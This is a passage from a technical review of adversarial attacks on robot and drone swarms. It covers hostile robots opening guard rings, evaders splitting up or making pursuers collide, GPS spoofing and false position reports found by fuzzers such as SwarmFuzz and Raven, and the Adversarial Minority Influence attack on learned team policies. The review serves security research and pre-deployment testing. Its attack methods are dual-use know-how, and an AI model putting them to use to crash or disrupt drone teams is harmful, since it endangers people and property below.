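In *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms* (2020), Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak simulated an attack of this kind on SHARKS, a protocol for circling a target. They had introduced SHARKS in *Secure and Decentralized Swarm Behavior with Autonomous Agents for Smart Cities* (2018), which suggested uses such as surrounding a house fire. That paper called the protocol "impervious" to some of the security threats that other swarms face, because it has no lead robots. SHARKS robots also don't exchange messages, so an adversary has nothing to intercept. The drawback, according to the 2020 paper, is that a robot cannot verify that its neighbor is legitimate.

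In each round of the simulation, a SHARKS robot follows two rules. Under the center rule, it moves c units away from the target if it is closer than an ideal distance by more than a set tolerance, and c units closer if it is too far. Under the dispersion rule, it faces its nearest neighbor, turns by 180 degrees plus a small extra angle, and moves d units. The extra angle, 20 degrees in these experiments, makes the swarm rotate around the target. The robot makes either move only if the space it would enter is free. Unlike the robots in the illustration, it reacts to one neighbor at a time and does not compare the gaps on its two sides.

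The hostile robots run nearly the same program as the honest ones. They keep the same distance from the target, but they move away only from each other. They enter the ring together at one point, then spread out at a fifth of the normal pace. The honest robots retreat from them as they would from any neighbor and end up crowded into the rest of the circle.

Wolf and colleagues tested 3,024 configurations three times each, with 8 to 64 honest robots and 2 to 8 hostile ones. They also varied the ideal distance, the tolerance, the sizes of the two movements and the start of the attack. They measured success as the largest gap that opened during the first 10,000 rounds, divided by the circumference of the ring.

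Against eight honest robots, two hostile ones opened an average of 23.54 percent of the ring, or about 85 degrees, close to the 90 in the illustration. Against 64 honest robots, two hostile ones opened 6.53 percent and eight opened 7.81 percent. In the smallest swarm, two hostile robots did better than a larger group because they could move farther apart. Timing mattered less, with the opening averaging 12.37 percent when the hostile robots started along with the others and 13.62 percent when they waited for a stable ring.

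The attack failed completely at one setting, where the robots moved 1 unit away from their nearest neighbor for every half unit they moved to correct their distance from the target (d = 1.0, c = 0.5). At the other three combinations of c and d, the opening averaged 16 to 19 percent. The researchers attribute the failure to strong dispersion, which lets honest robots prioritize getting away from a hostile one. This may be an easy defense, but the hostile robots always used the same c and d as the honest ones, so the study does not show whether attackers with their own settings would have succeeded.

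Wolf and colleagues conclude that the attack works better on small swarms. But a ring with fewer robots has wider gaps even when undisturbed. If n honest robots are perfectly spaced, each gap takes up 1/n of the ring.

| Honest robots | Hostile robots | Reported opening | Natural gap (1/n) | Opening as a multiple of the natural gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 23.54% | 12.5% | 1.9 |
| 64 | 2 | 6.53% | 1.6% | 4.2 |
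| 64 | 8 | 7.81% | 1.6% | 5.0 |

By this measure, the attack distorted the large swarm more than the small one. The small swarm still leaves an intruder the widest opening, but more than half of that width would be there without the attack.

Comparing the openings with the natural gap can also exaggerate the attack's effect. The natural gap assumes perfect spacing, which moving robots rarely achieve, while the study recorded the largest gap in thousands of rounds. If robots stood at random points on a circle, their largest gap would average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n of the circumference, which is 34 percent for eight robots and 7.4 percent for 64. The largest gap in an undisturbed SHARKS ring probably falls between the values for random and perfect spacing, as do the two openings made by a hostile pair. Wolf and colleagues give no results for the same swarms without hostile robots, so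 it is unclear how much of each opening the attack caused.

The averages may understate the attack where it worked. The three successful combinations of c and d average 17.6 percent, but the results for the different starting times average 13.2 percent. These figures agree only if the failed setting counts as zero. If the openings in the table include the same zeros, the successful attacks opened about 31, 9 and 10 percent. The results for 64 robots would then exceed what random spacing produces, which would make a real effect more likely there. However, 31 percent would be hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that no attack disrupted more than 25 percent of the ring, unless they meant averages.

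A denser swarm or a smaller ring would narrow the opening but also bring the robots closer together, and the simulation did not count collisions. It also did not include a moving target or real sensors.

### Herding attackers that split up

Defenders can also use a ring to trap a hostile swarm and lead it away, which avoids shooting drones down over a crowded city. *Herding an Adversarial Swarm in an Obstacle Environment* (Chipade and Panagou, 2019) describes one such method, called StringNet. The defending drones gather in the attackers' expected path and link up with strings or some other barrier. They then close the net around the attackers and move it to a safe area. The defenders do not need to know the attackers' control program.

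StringNet requires attackers that avoid the defenders and the strings, cannot break through, and stay together as a flock. Avoidance is a reasonable assumption for a drone whose owner wants it back, and *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) relies on similar behavior to cage a hijacked drone. It is less plausible for a drone that destroys itself as it strikes, because its owner expects to lose it anyway. The original StringNet is also flat. *Herding an Adversarial Swarm in Three-dimensional Spaces* (Zhang, Chipade and Panagou, 2020) replaces it with a closed shape made of triangular nets, but tests this only in simulation.

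The simplest way for attackers to defeat StringNet is to split up. In *Multi-Swarm Herding*, Chipade and Panagou (2020) acknowledge that assuming attackers stay together is restrictive, and they consider attackers that separate when they notice the defenders so that at least some can fly around them. The strings have a maximum length R, which limits how wide the defenders can make the net. A closed net of n defenders can enclose a circle with a radius of at most (R/2) × cot(180°/n). With 10-meter strings, 18 defenders can enclose a circle about 28 meters in radius. Divided into three groups of six, they can enclose three circles, each less than 9 meters in radius, with a combined area only 28 percent as large.

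Chipade and Panagou propose that the defenders split as well. When the attackers spread beyond a set limit, a clustering program sorts them into groups by position and velocity. A second program assigns each group as many defenders as it has attackers. It picks defenders already connected in an unbroken line and keeps their total flight distance short. Each line then closes around its group. In a simulation with 18 drones on each side, five attackers broke away from the other thirteen, and one of the two groups later split again. The defenders formed three nets and herded all the attackers to safe areas.

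The proposal assumes that the defenders are faster than the attackers and at least as numerous, and that no group has fewer than three attackers. The last condition matters most, because a closed net takes at least three defenders. If all 18 attackers flew separately, surrounding each one at the same time would take 54 defenders. Chipade and Panagou also warn that the exact assignment may take too long to compute with more than 100 drones, and they offer a faster approximation. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a similar difficulty in planning where the defenders should gather.

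In *Aerial Swarm Defense by StringNet Herding*, Chipade, Marella and Panagou (2021) suggest capturing or intercepting attackers that fly alone. Over a city, interception brings back the danger to people below that herding was meant to avoid. The team flew StringNet outdoors with real quadrotors, but only against a single swarm. The evidence for the splitting attack and the response to it comes only from simulation.

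*Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* (2026) gives conditions on ground robots' speeds and movements under which they keep an intruder surrounded whatever it does. The paper shows that this guarantee holds if and only if the robots follow a strategy from a certain class, so a compromised robot that departs from those strategies removes the guarantee.

### Evaders that make pursuers collide

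Pursuit teams can look very strong against an evader that reacts predictably. In *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported capture rates near 100 percent in simulation and flew the same trained policy on real quadrotors. Their evader was faster than the pursuers, but it followed a fixed rule that pushed it away from pursuers, obstacles and walls, and it never tried to exploit the pursuers' reactions.

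In *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Llanes, Williams and colleagues (2026), from Georgia Tech and Sandia National Laboratories, trained evader drones to reach a goal defended by an equal number of pursuers. The pursuers could accelerate harder, so an evader on its own was likely to lose. Training rewarded the evaders for reaching the goal and for every collision between pursuers. The evaders learned to cross paths or maneuver abruptly so that the drones chasing them ran into each other.

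This worked because each pursuer received only its own state and the motion of the evader it was chasing, with no information about the other pursuers. The pursuers were therefore not a team, but the evaders linked the pursuers' movements by bringing two targets together.

Llanes and colleagues tested two ways for a drone to chase an evader. In pure pursuit, the drone steers toward the evader's current position and matches its velocity. In proportional navigation, it responds to changes in the direction to the evader, and the version tested also accounted for the evader's acceleration. The table shows the share of evaders that reached the goal in simulation.

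| How the evaders trained | 2 vs. 2, pure pursuit | 2 vs. 2, proportional navigation | 4 vs. 4, pure pursuit | 4 vs. 4, proportional navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a team against several pursuers | 96.5% | 94% | 86% | 54% |
| One evader against one pursuer | 23% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Without pursuers | 14% | 11% | 6% | 8% |

Cooperation appears to have made the difference, because evaders that had learned only to fly to the goal or to escape a single pursuer rarely got through. Other researchers' hand-designed guidance method succeeded 79 percent of the time in the two-against-two case with proportional navigation. With four on each side, the evaders sometimes surrounded the pursuers and made them bunch up until they collided. However, the evaders' success rate fell to 54 percent against the better chasing rule, so the tactic does not necessarily get stronger with larger groups.

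The hardware test used four palm-sized Crazyflie drones, two evaders and two pursuers, that flew at less than 1 meter per second. The evaders first passed the pursuers, then led them together and continued to the goal. The evaders seem to have exploited the pursuers' response to acceleration by moving up and down. The paper plots one flight and gives no success rate for repeated trials.

The experiment counted a collision whenever pursuers came within half a meter of each other, even if they did not touch. A pursuer had to come within 0.2 meters of an evader to catch it, so the rules favored the evaders. The evaders also knew every drone's position, from a motion-capture system, and which pursuer was chasing which evader. An adversary outdoors would have to work this out from his own sensors. The flight demonstrates in hardware that drones can draw uncoordinated pursuers together, but it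 does not show that they can make real interceptors crash.

In the simulations of *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), pursuers that trained together learned to avoid crashing into each other by attempting captures in quick succession instead of all at once. They seldom surrounded the evader, possibly because the small arena made it easy enough to catch without encirclement. They did not face evaders like those of Llanes and colleagues, so it is unclear whether staggering their attempts would have protected them.

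### Evidence outside the laboratory

No published account appears to describe a confirmed attack in which a hostile party opened a robot guard ring, escaped a robotic herding net or made pursuing drones collide in actual use. This is only weak evidence that such systems are safe, because there have been few of them to attack.

Splitting up would be the easiest tactic to transfer to real use, because it requires no access to the defenders' machines and little knowledge of their software. Attack drones launched in a salvo also do not need to stay close together. Holding a ring open is harder, because the adversary needs either compromised members or outside robots that the defenders mistake for their own.

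## Causing collisions through positions and avoidance rules

Llanes and colleagues' evaders drew pursuers into one another, but those pursuers had no information about their teammates. Coordinated teams usually guard against such collisions by giving every drone its neighbors' positions and a rule for keeping clear of them. The rule makes a drone move whenever something comes close or a neighbor's reported position seems too close or too far away. An adversary can therefore push a drone into something else by bringing an object near it or supplying a false position.

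### An intruder that never touches the team

In 2022 Jung and colleagues built SwarmFlawFinder, a fuzzer, to search for such failures. A fuzzer tests software by feeding it many varied inputs and watching for failures. Each input is a starting position and a behavior for an outside robot that flies near a simulated team. The robot can push a drone against its direction of flight, chase it, fly between two drones to separate them, or herd the group from its edge. It tries not to touch the drones, and a collision with it does not count as a failure. A mission fails only if a team member hits a teammate or an obstacle, or if the team takes more than about twice its usual time.

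Ordinary fuzzers measure progress by how much of a program's code the tests have run. This works poorly for drones because their control programs repeat the same code throughout a flight, and a few tests cover most of it. Two flights can also run the same lines and end very differently. Jung and colleagues instead measured how much the intruder had changed each drone's movement. They used a counterfactual definition of causation, in which the intruder caused a movement if the drone would not have made it without the intruder.

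To apply this, the tool repeats the simulation with one object removed at a time, first the intruder, then an obstacle, then each teammate. Each time, it records how far the drone's position differs from the original run. If Δₖ is the difference after removing object k, then

share of object k = Δₖ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

Suppose a drone would have been 3 meters from its actual position without the intruder, 1 meter away without the obstacle, and in the same place without its teammates. The intruder's share is then 75 percent, the obstacle's 25 percent, and the teammates' zero.

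The tool calculates these shares throughout the flight and compares the resulting profile with those of earlier tests. It tries small variations of the intrusion if the profile is new, and makes a large change if the profile resembles an earlier one. In 24 hours of testing per algorithm, the tool found on average about 26 percent more failures than a version without the measure.

The shares can also help explain a crash. In one test, the intruder drove the leader of a four-drone team toward a teammate, which then hit a wall. The leader's profile showed no influence from that teammate, although the two were very close. Jung and colleagues checked the code and found that the leader had no rule for avoiding its teammates. The developers had left it out because they expected the leader always to fly ahead of the others.

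SwarmFlawFinder ran 5,994 simulated missions on four algorithms, with teams of 4 to 15 drones, and 4,684 of them failed. Many of these failures were repeats, so Jung and colleagues grouped similar cases and counted 42 flaws that the developers confirmed, of which 28 were crashes and 14 were delays or complete stalls. They traced these flaws to 15 root causes. The researchers needed algorithms with published code that ran, showed real cooperation and allowed outside objects, so the four are not a random sample.

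Some of the causes lay in how drones avoid obstacles. In a rescue algorithm, a drone that met an obstacle chose another path without checking whether that path was free, so two drones that the intruder had driven into a corner collided while trying to escape. Other causes did not involve avoidance. For example, one search algorithm assigned tasks to drones that had already crashed and then waited for them indefinitely.

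The researchers reproduced several failures with real drones in the laboratory. In the first, four drones carried an object on strings while a moving obstacle approached, which they could normally avoid. The intruder flew between the leader and a follower, so the leader had to avoid both the intruder and the obstacle while heading for its destination. The three resulting directions combined to steer the leader into the obstacle, and the whole team fell. The researchers also reproduced the crash into the wall and a stall. In the stall, one drone was stuck behind a wall, but the leader flew on because the team's average position was still advancing.

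### Choosing the intruder's next move

SwarmFlawFinder's repeated simulations take a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues count 19 extra runs per time step for a 15-drone search, or more than 26,000 for a single test of 1,400 steps. Its intruder also keeps to one behavior for the whole flight, even if the team's situation changes.

RSFuzz, the paper's own tool, replaces the extra runs with a score for how close the team is to breaking five rules: keep away from obstacles, stay below a speed limit, stay below an acceleration limit, keep a suitable distance from neighbors, and get closer to the destination. At each step, RSFuzz picks the drone with the most influence on those around it. It then simulates several nearby positions for the intruder and chooses the one that lowers the score most.

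The table shows how many of 2,000 simulated missions failed under each method.

| Algorithm and team size | SwarmFlawFinder | RSFuzz, one intruder | RSFuzz, several intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm, 4 drones | 1,521 | 1,803 | 1,947 |
| Pietro's search and rescue, 15 drones | 1,691 | 1,961 | 1,994 |
| Howard's navigation, 6 drones | 583 | 1,047 | 1,319 |

Without an intruder, only 2 to 6 percent of missions failed. The column for one intruder is the more realistic of the two RSFuzz results, because in the other version each intruder can appear instantly at a new position, which no real drone can do, although only one is active at a time. The comparison also depends partly on the researchers' reconstruction of SwarmFlawFinder, because its code for the search and rescue algorithm was not public.

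Both parts of the method matter. On Adaptive Swarm, placing an intruder at random near a random drone caused 278 failures. Choosing the most influential drone raised this to 373, using the score alone raised it to 514, and combining the two produced the 1,803 in the table. Because proximity alone caused far fewer failures, an adversary would need a good model of the team as well as a drone.

With four drones in Adaptive Swarm, about 10 percent of the failures were collisions between teammates, and the rest were crashes into obstacles. With eight drones, collisions between teammates made up 68 percent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this increase to the number of distances each drone has to maintain at once.

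RSFuzz found more distinct flaws than the older SwarmFlawFinder in all three algorithms but missed every stall and delay that SwarmFlawFinder had found in Adaptive Swarm. RSFuzz's score guided the intruder toward crashes, which ended the missions before they could run out of time. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the rule about progress, but for now, anyone testing for both kinds of failure would do better to use both tools.

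They also reproduced a collision using small Crazyflie drones. One part of Adaptive Swarm assigns each drone a place in the formation without considering obstacles, and another steers it there while avoiding them. The intruder occupied one drone's assigned place, and that drone hit a teammate when it swerved to avoid the intruder.

### One drone's false position, another drone's crash

An outside robot has to fly close to the team, where someone may notice it. Yao and colleagues study an adversary who stays out of the formation and spoofs one drone's satellite positioning. Their tool, SwarmFuzz, searches for missions in which spoofing one drone makes a different one crash. The spoofed drone avoids the collision, so it is hard to identify as the source.

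A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let the first number in each pair be a drone's speed to the right and the second its speed forward, in meters per second. The drone's mission rule gives (0, 3), straight toward the destination, but an obstacle lies 12 meters ahead. The avoidance rule adds (1, 0):

(0, 3) + (1, 0) = (1, 3)

The drone draws level with the obstacle after 4 seconds, having moved 4 meters to the right. If the obstacle extends 2 meters to each side of the original path, the drone clears it.

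Now a teammate on the left receives a false satellite position that puts it farther left than it is, and passes this on. The formation rule tries to close the apparent gap by adding (−1, 0):

(0, 3) + (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (0, 3)

The drone flies straight into the obstacle at 3 meters per second. Its avoidance rule still works as before, but the formation rule cancels its effect.

Real avoidance rules usually push harder as the obstacle gets closer, so the arrows rarely cancel for the whole approach, and the duration of the spoofing matters. If it ends early, the drone can still pass on the right. If the false pull is strong and lasts long enough, the drone crosses over and passes safely on the left. The drone collides when the false pull shifts it too far left to pass on the right but not far enough to clear the obstacle on the left.

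The first version of SwarmFuzz maps how strongly each drone influences the others and ranks the drones with PageRank, a method best known for ranking web pages. It spoofs an influential drone, picks the drone that passes closest to the obstacle as the likely victim, and adjusts the spoofing in small steps to bring the victim closer to it.

The 2026 extension uses a binary search instead. It simulates the mission once without spoofing and once with spoofing throughout. If the second drone passes the obstacle on opposite sides in these two flights, some intermediate spoofing duration should make it hit the obstacle. The tool tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the interval in which the drone still changes sides, and repeats.

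Yao and colleagues tested both methods on two published control algorithms. The Vicsek algorithm, a 2018 design that shares its name with the 1995 averaging model, guides a team to a destination. The Olfati-Saber algorithm, from 2002, guides a team in exploring an area. The tests used one obstacle for the first algorithm and 14 for the second. The table gives the share of 100 simulated missions per setting in which the tool found a flaw, meaning that a drone other than the deceived one crashed or stopped making progress.

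| Method and algorithm | False shift in position | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph method, Vicsek | 5 m | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| | 10 m | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Binary search, Vicsek | 5 m | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| | 10 m | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Binary search, Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| | 10 m | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The graph method averaged 48.8 percent on Vicsek but found nothing on Olfati-Saber, where its map of influence identified the wrong pairs of drones. Binary search averaged 60.2 percent on Vicsek and 86.5 percent on Olfati-Saber. These averages do not show that Olfati-Saber is less safe than Vicsek, because its missions had far more obstacles and allowed more kinds of collision.

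A larger false shift raised the success rate in every setting. With binary search on Vicsek, increasing the shift from 5 to 10 meters raised the average success rate from 51 to 69 percent. This fits the example above, since a larger apparent gap produces a stronger pull.

Larger teams were also more vulnerable. Yao and colleagues attribute this to density, because they placed all the teams within the same starting range, which left 15 drones less room than five. The search method may also account for some of the increase. Binary search considers every pair of a deceived drone and a victim, and a team of five has 20 such pairs while a team of 15 has 210, so the tool is more likely to find at least one that works in the larger team. The results therefore do not show that a large team with generous spacing is equally vulnerable.

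Drones under attack can still crash when avoidance takes priority over formation. The Vicsek algorithm puts formation first, and its drones crashed into the obstacle much as in the example. The Olfati-Saber algorithm puts avoidance first and lets a drone stop if it cannot find a way through. In one simulated crash, the false position drew a drone toward an obstacle, where its neighbors boxed it in and another drone ran into it. In another, two drones collided when their paths crossed while one was going around an obstacle.

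The attack depends on detailed knowledge of the mission. Yao and colleagues suggest that the adversary could get the team's route from simulation data and either look up an obstacle along it or place one there. The adversary also has to deceive one drone without disturbing its neighbors' satellite reception. In both algorithms the drones avoid collisions using satellite positions alone, so a camera that detected the obstacle could stop the attack.

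Checking whether a drone reports different positions to different neighbors would not expose the attack, because the deceived drone sends the same false position to all of them.

### A single false message

SwarmFuzz shifts the deceived drone's position sideways by a constant amount. Yeke and colleagues asked how few false reports an adversary needs when choosing each one separately. Their tool, Raven, searches for brief changes in a robot's reported position that stay within normal satellite positioning error and don't imply an impossible jump.

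The false report could come from a compromised member or a spoofed receiver. It could also come through Remote ID, the radio broadcast of identity and position that the United States has required from drones since March 2024. These broadcasts have no encryption or authentication, so a team that used them to avoid other aircraft could not tell a real broadcast from a forged one.

Raven searches for attacks that make a robot collide with another robot or an obstacle. It also searches for attacks that disrupt a mission without a crash, by herding a robot into a chosen area, leaving it stuck in one place, or sending it on a long detour. For each goal, the researchers write a condition that holds in a safe mission, for example that a robot's distance from an obstacle always exceeds its own radius. Raven then varies the false reports until a simulated mission violates the condition.

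The tests covered two avoidance methods, ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) and GLAS. In ORCA, each robot rules out velocities that would soon lead to a collision, assuming that its neighbors will do their share of the avoiding. It then picks the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one. GLAS is a neural network that learned to steer a robot using local information by imitating a planner with access to the whole map.

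With five false reports per mission, Raven reached every goal in 10 out of 10 runs, except herding on GLAS, where it succeeded in nine. On ORCA, a single false report was also enough for each of the five goals. On GLAS, one was enough for both kinds of collision, while herding, trapping and delaying a robot each took three.

Yeke and colleagues trace the attacks to five design flaws. The first is that ORCA reacts too strongly to new information. It can change a robot's velocity abruptly at each step, so one false report may send the robot around the wrong side of an obstacle. GLAS changes velocity more smoothly, which probably explains why some attacks on it needed more false reports. Smoothing the incoming data would help, but too much smoothing would delay a robot's reaction to a real hazard.

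Another flaw is that both methods assume perfect communication and measurement. Both also plan only a short way ahead, so dodging an apparent neighbor can commit a robot to a much longer route that its plan didn't account for. Planning farther ahead takes more computing time.

The fourth flaw is that GLAS seems to have been trained in too narrow a range of conditions. When the researchers increased the robots' radius, the robots crashed into each other. The last flaw is that ORCA guarantees safety only while a safe velocity exists. A false position can rule out every remaining safe velocity, and the robot then takes the least dangerous option, which may still end in a collision.

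The attack is harder when other robots stand between the deceived robot and its victim. Raven needed about ten false reports in that case, compared with about five when the two were next to each other. It still found attacks in teams of eight with only one deceived robot.

The hardware test produced a much milder effect than the simulated crashes. Three Crazyflie drones flew in a 6-by-6-meter indoor area, where a motion-capture system measured their positions. After the researchers inserted false data as an insider might, one drone took the longer way around an obstacle, but no drones collided. This shows in hardware that a false report from one drone can redirect another. The researchers did not transmit a false satellite signal.

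### Simulated success is not a field success rate

A result of 94 percent in the SwarmFuzz table means that the tool found at least one working attack in 94 of 100 simulated missions, often after several tries. The tool can rerun the same mission with a different drone or timing until something crashes. An adversary in the field gets only one flight, so the result does not mean that an adversary would succeed in 94 of 100 attempts.

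The result depends heavily on this advantage, as comparisons with random search show. With five drones running the Vicsek algorithm and a 10-meter shift, the graph method found a flaw in 49 percent of missions, while random choices of drone and timing found one in 8 percent. In Raven's tests, five random false reports caused a collision in 10 percent of runs and never herded, trapped or delayed a robot.

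An attack that works in simulation can fail if its timing is off. Yeke and colleagues took an attack that had trapped a robot with one false report and sent the report up to 2 seconds earlier or later. The attack worked in three of five trials. The later reports failed because the robots had already passed the obstacle.

The simulations also leave out difficulties an adversary would face outdoors. Yao and colleagues changed the position readings in software and did not model wind or other disturbances, though a gust could push a drone clear of the obstacle or into it. Raven's more realistic simulator ran the actual PX4 software, a widely used open-source autopilot, but still could not reproduce every condition of a real site.

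The largest gap may be between the tested algorithms and the software on most drones. Yeke and colleagues found that the open-source autopilots PX4, ArduPilot and Paparazzi do not use other robots' positions to plan a drone's next movement, so a drone with only this software has no team avoidance rule to exploit. The results apply more directly to teams whose designers have added such a rule. The maker of the Kiwi claims to have done so, but none of these studies tested the Kiwi's software.

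Simulation can also understate the danger. SwarmFuzz spoofs the position of only one drone, and only sideways, while Raven found that deceiving several robots made attacks easier. Cameras might expose a false position, but Yeke and colleagues examined 32,190 PX4 flight logs and found that only 0.8 percent of the aircraft used vision sensors.

None of the four research groups reports a confirmed attack in which an intruder or a false position made one team member crash into another. Armies jam and spoof satellite signals in war, and interference has brought down drones at shows, but the loss of a drone's own position does not show that it misled its neighbors.

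### Testing a mission before takeoff

Designers benefit from being able to retry a mission, because they want to find any attack that works, even one an adversary is unlikely to discover. They give the tool the control algorithm, the number of drones, the obstacles and the size of the position error the drones should withstand. The tool first runs the mission without interference, then looks for failures and identifies the drones and circumstances involved. The designers can then change the formation or the balance between rules and repeat the test.

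SwarmFuzz is fast enough for designers to use in testing their missions. On the Vicsek missions, the graph method took about 20 minutes to find a flaw, using about ten simulated flights of 2 minutes each. Binary search took about four times as long. Yao and colleagues found that missions in which a drone passes close to an obstacle were generally the most vulnerable, so designers could test those first and compare satellite readings with other sensors near the obstacles. Adversaries who know the algorithm and the mission can run the same tests, because the researchers have published their tools.

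Repairing one flaw can create another problem. Jung and colleagues stopped Adaptive Swarm's drones from flying into walls by limiting the pull toward the team, but this often left the team stuck until the researchers added another fix. When they combined all their repairs for that algorithm, two conflicted. One made drones respond to obstacles from farther away, and the other changed how strongly they responded. The researchers had to find intermediate values by hand, then run SwarmFlawFinder for another 24 hours to check that the original flaws were gone.

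A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a flaw. SwarmFuzz's graph method reports a mission as resilient if it finds no attack. It would have cleared every Olfati-Saber mission, but binary search later found flaws in most of them. When Yeke and colleagues ran the original SwarmFuzz on ORCA and GLAS, it found no collisions, although Raven found them in every run. They had adapted SwarmFuzz to algorithms it was not built for, so the result doesn't show much about which tool is better in general.

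## Misleading robots that learned to cooperate

Engineers wrote most of the coordination rules that SwarmFlawFinder, SwarmFuzz and Raven exploited, and an adversary could read those rules. When robots learn to cooperate through practice, each one runs a neural network that contains no such rules to read. An adversary can still look for the team's weaknesses by training a robot against it until that robot finds movements that mislead the others.

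### How teams learn and why they remain exploitable

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, the whole team receives a single shared reward at each time step, and training adjusts the robots' policies to increase the total reward over time. The shared reward does not show whether any one robot's action helped. Many methods therefore also train a central value function, a network that estimates how much reward the team can expect from a given situation and set of actions, and use it to work out each robot's contribution.

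A robot that trains with cooperative teammates learns to treat their movements as useful information. If the others are heading north, for example, the group is probably gathering there. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) warns that robots trained among perfect partners can come to rely on them too much. If a teammate later behaves differently, the robot faces situations that rarely or never came up in training, and it may respond poorly.

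The other robots' policies stay fixed after deployment, so the adversary can treat those robots as part of the environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the most harmful movements for his own robot. He doesn't need access to their sensors or messages, because his robot changes what they observe by moving.

Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using games between two simulated players. In one game, a humanoid had to run past a blocker. The adversarial blocker learned to collapse on the ground in odd postures instead of standing in the way, and the runner usually lost. When the researchers hid the blocker's movements from the runner, the runner nearly always got past, so the blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw.

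### Adversarial Minority Influence

Li and colleagues extended the idea from two opponents to a cooperating team. In their attack, Adversarial Minority Influence (AMI), one compromised member misleads the rest, called the victims. The adversary cannot alter what the victims sense, choose which robot to control, or see the victims' networks and rewards. It trains in a simulator with access to the simulator's full state and its own reward, but once deployed, it acts only on its own observations.

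The first difficulty is measuring the adversary's influence, since all the robots in a team affect one another. Li and colleagues start from mutual information, a standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

mutual information = H(v) − H(v | a)

Here a is the adversary's current action, v is a victim's next action, and H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. H(v) is the unpredictability of the victim's next action when the adversary's action is unknown, and H(v | a) is the unpredictability that remains once the adversary's action is known. Both terms also take into account the current state and the victims' current actions.

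An adversary that tried to maximize this whole expression could either increase H(v) by making the victim less predictable or reduce H(v | a) by matching its own actions to what the victim was going to do anyway. Reducing H(v | a) is much easier, because only the adversary's policy can change, but it does no harm. Li and colleagues therefore drop H(v | a) and keep H(v).

An example with invented figures shows how mutual information differs from the entropy H(v) alone. When the adversary moves normally, a victim joins the group 95 percent of the time and wanders off 5 percent of the time, which gives an entropy of 0.29 bits. When the adversary circles nearby, the victim is equally likely to join or wander off, which gives 1 bit. If the adversary always circles, H(v) and H(v | a) are both 1 bit because knowing its action adds nothing, so the mutual information is zero. The mutual information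 is also zero if the adversary always moves normally. H(v) is 1 bit for circling and 0.29 bits for normal movement, so using it alone as the reward favors disruption.

The experiments support dropping the term. An attack that used the full mutual information often did worse than one with no measure of influence, and giving the mutual information more weight made the results even worse.

However, an unpredictable victim does not necessarily harm the team. Li and colleagues therefore add a second learner, the "targeted adversarial oracle", which proposes a harmful target action for each victim at every step. It has access to the full state of the simulation and is trained on the adversary's reward, so it learns which combinations of actions make the team fail. It also learns to settle on a definite target for a victim that responds strongly to the adversary. If a victim hardly responds, the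 proposals stay varied, and the adversary mainly tries to keep that victim from taking its best action. The adversary needs the oracle only during training.

The influence I now measures how close the victims' actions, as predicted by a separate network, come to these targets. When the robots choose from a short list of actions, I is the negative of the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the target. Suppose a victim has a 70 percent chance of joining the group, 20 percent of waiting and 10 percent of leaving, and the target is to leave. It contributes −(0.7 + 0.2 + 0.9) = −1.8 to I. If the adversary moves in a way that changes the chances to 40, 20 and 40 percent, the contribution rises to −(0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6) = −1.2.

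The adversary learns to maximize

r + λI

where r rewards the harm itself and λ sets the weight of the influence. With λ at zero, the method is the same as that of Gleave and colleagues. A moderate value worked best. A very large one could make training unstable and magnify errors in the predictions.

### One robot lured from the group

Li and colleagues tested AMI in an indoor arena on ten e-puck2s, small wheeled robots used in research. The robots started at random positions and had to gather in one place. The team and the adversary had learned their policies in simulation, and these stayed fixed on the real robots. The adversary's reward was the distance between the robots.

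The researchers compared AMI with four earlier attacks, running ten physical trials with each method. On average, AMI scored 5.43 points higher on the adversary's reward than the best of the earlier attacks, and its advantage over each was statistically significant. Under the earlier attacks, the adversary moved away while the victims gathered as usual. Under AMI, the adversary lured one victim away from the others to join it. The paper shows this in a photograph of the robots' final positions but does not report how many trials ended this way.

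A hardware demonstration showed that one robot can mislead another through movement alone, though the adversary drew away only one of nine victims. The score also exaggerates the deception somewhat, because it rises with the distance between robots, which an adversary can increase by driving off without misleading any of them.

In simulation, AMI had the best result in 10 of 12 tasks. Six were battles from the video game StarCraft II, a common test for cooperative policies, and six required several learners to move the joints of one simulated body. In a battle of ten units against eleven, the adversary lured some teammates into turning back, which split the team in two. The first group reached the enemy alone and died, and the enemy then concentrated its fire on the second. The victims also spread their shots over several enemies when they should have attacked one at a time.

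Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a team may lose such a battle simply because it has lost an ally. In their experiments, having one member act at random greatly increased the failure rate. The objection is serious for the StarCraft results, but it doesn't explain why AMI beat other attacks that also deprived the team of a member, or why the victim in the arena joined the adversary.

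The attack's relevance to guard rings is uncertain. Gathering requires robots to converge, while encirclement requires them to spread out, and Li and colleagues did not test a ring. Luring one robot out of a ring could open a gap, but its neighbors might adjust their spacing to close it.

Training the attack is another obstacle. The adversary must be able to run the victims' networks, though not read them, in a simulator realistic enough for the attack to carry over to real machines. The team's developers can do this easily, and Li and colleagues also offer AMI as a way to test policies before deployment. An outsider would first have to get working copies of the policies, for example from a captured robot, or train good imitations.

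### Training robots to depend less on each other

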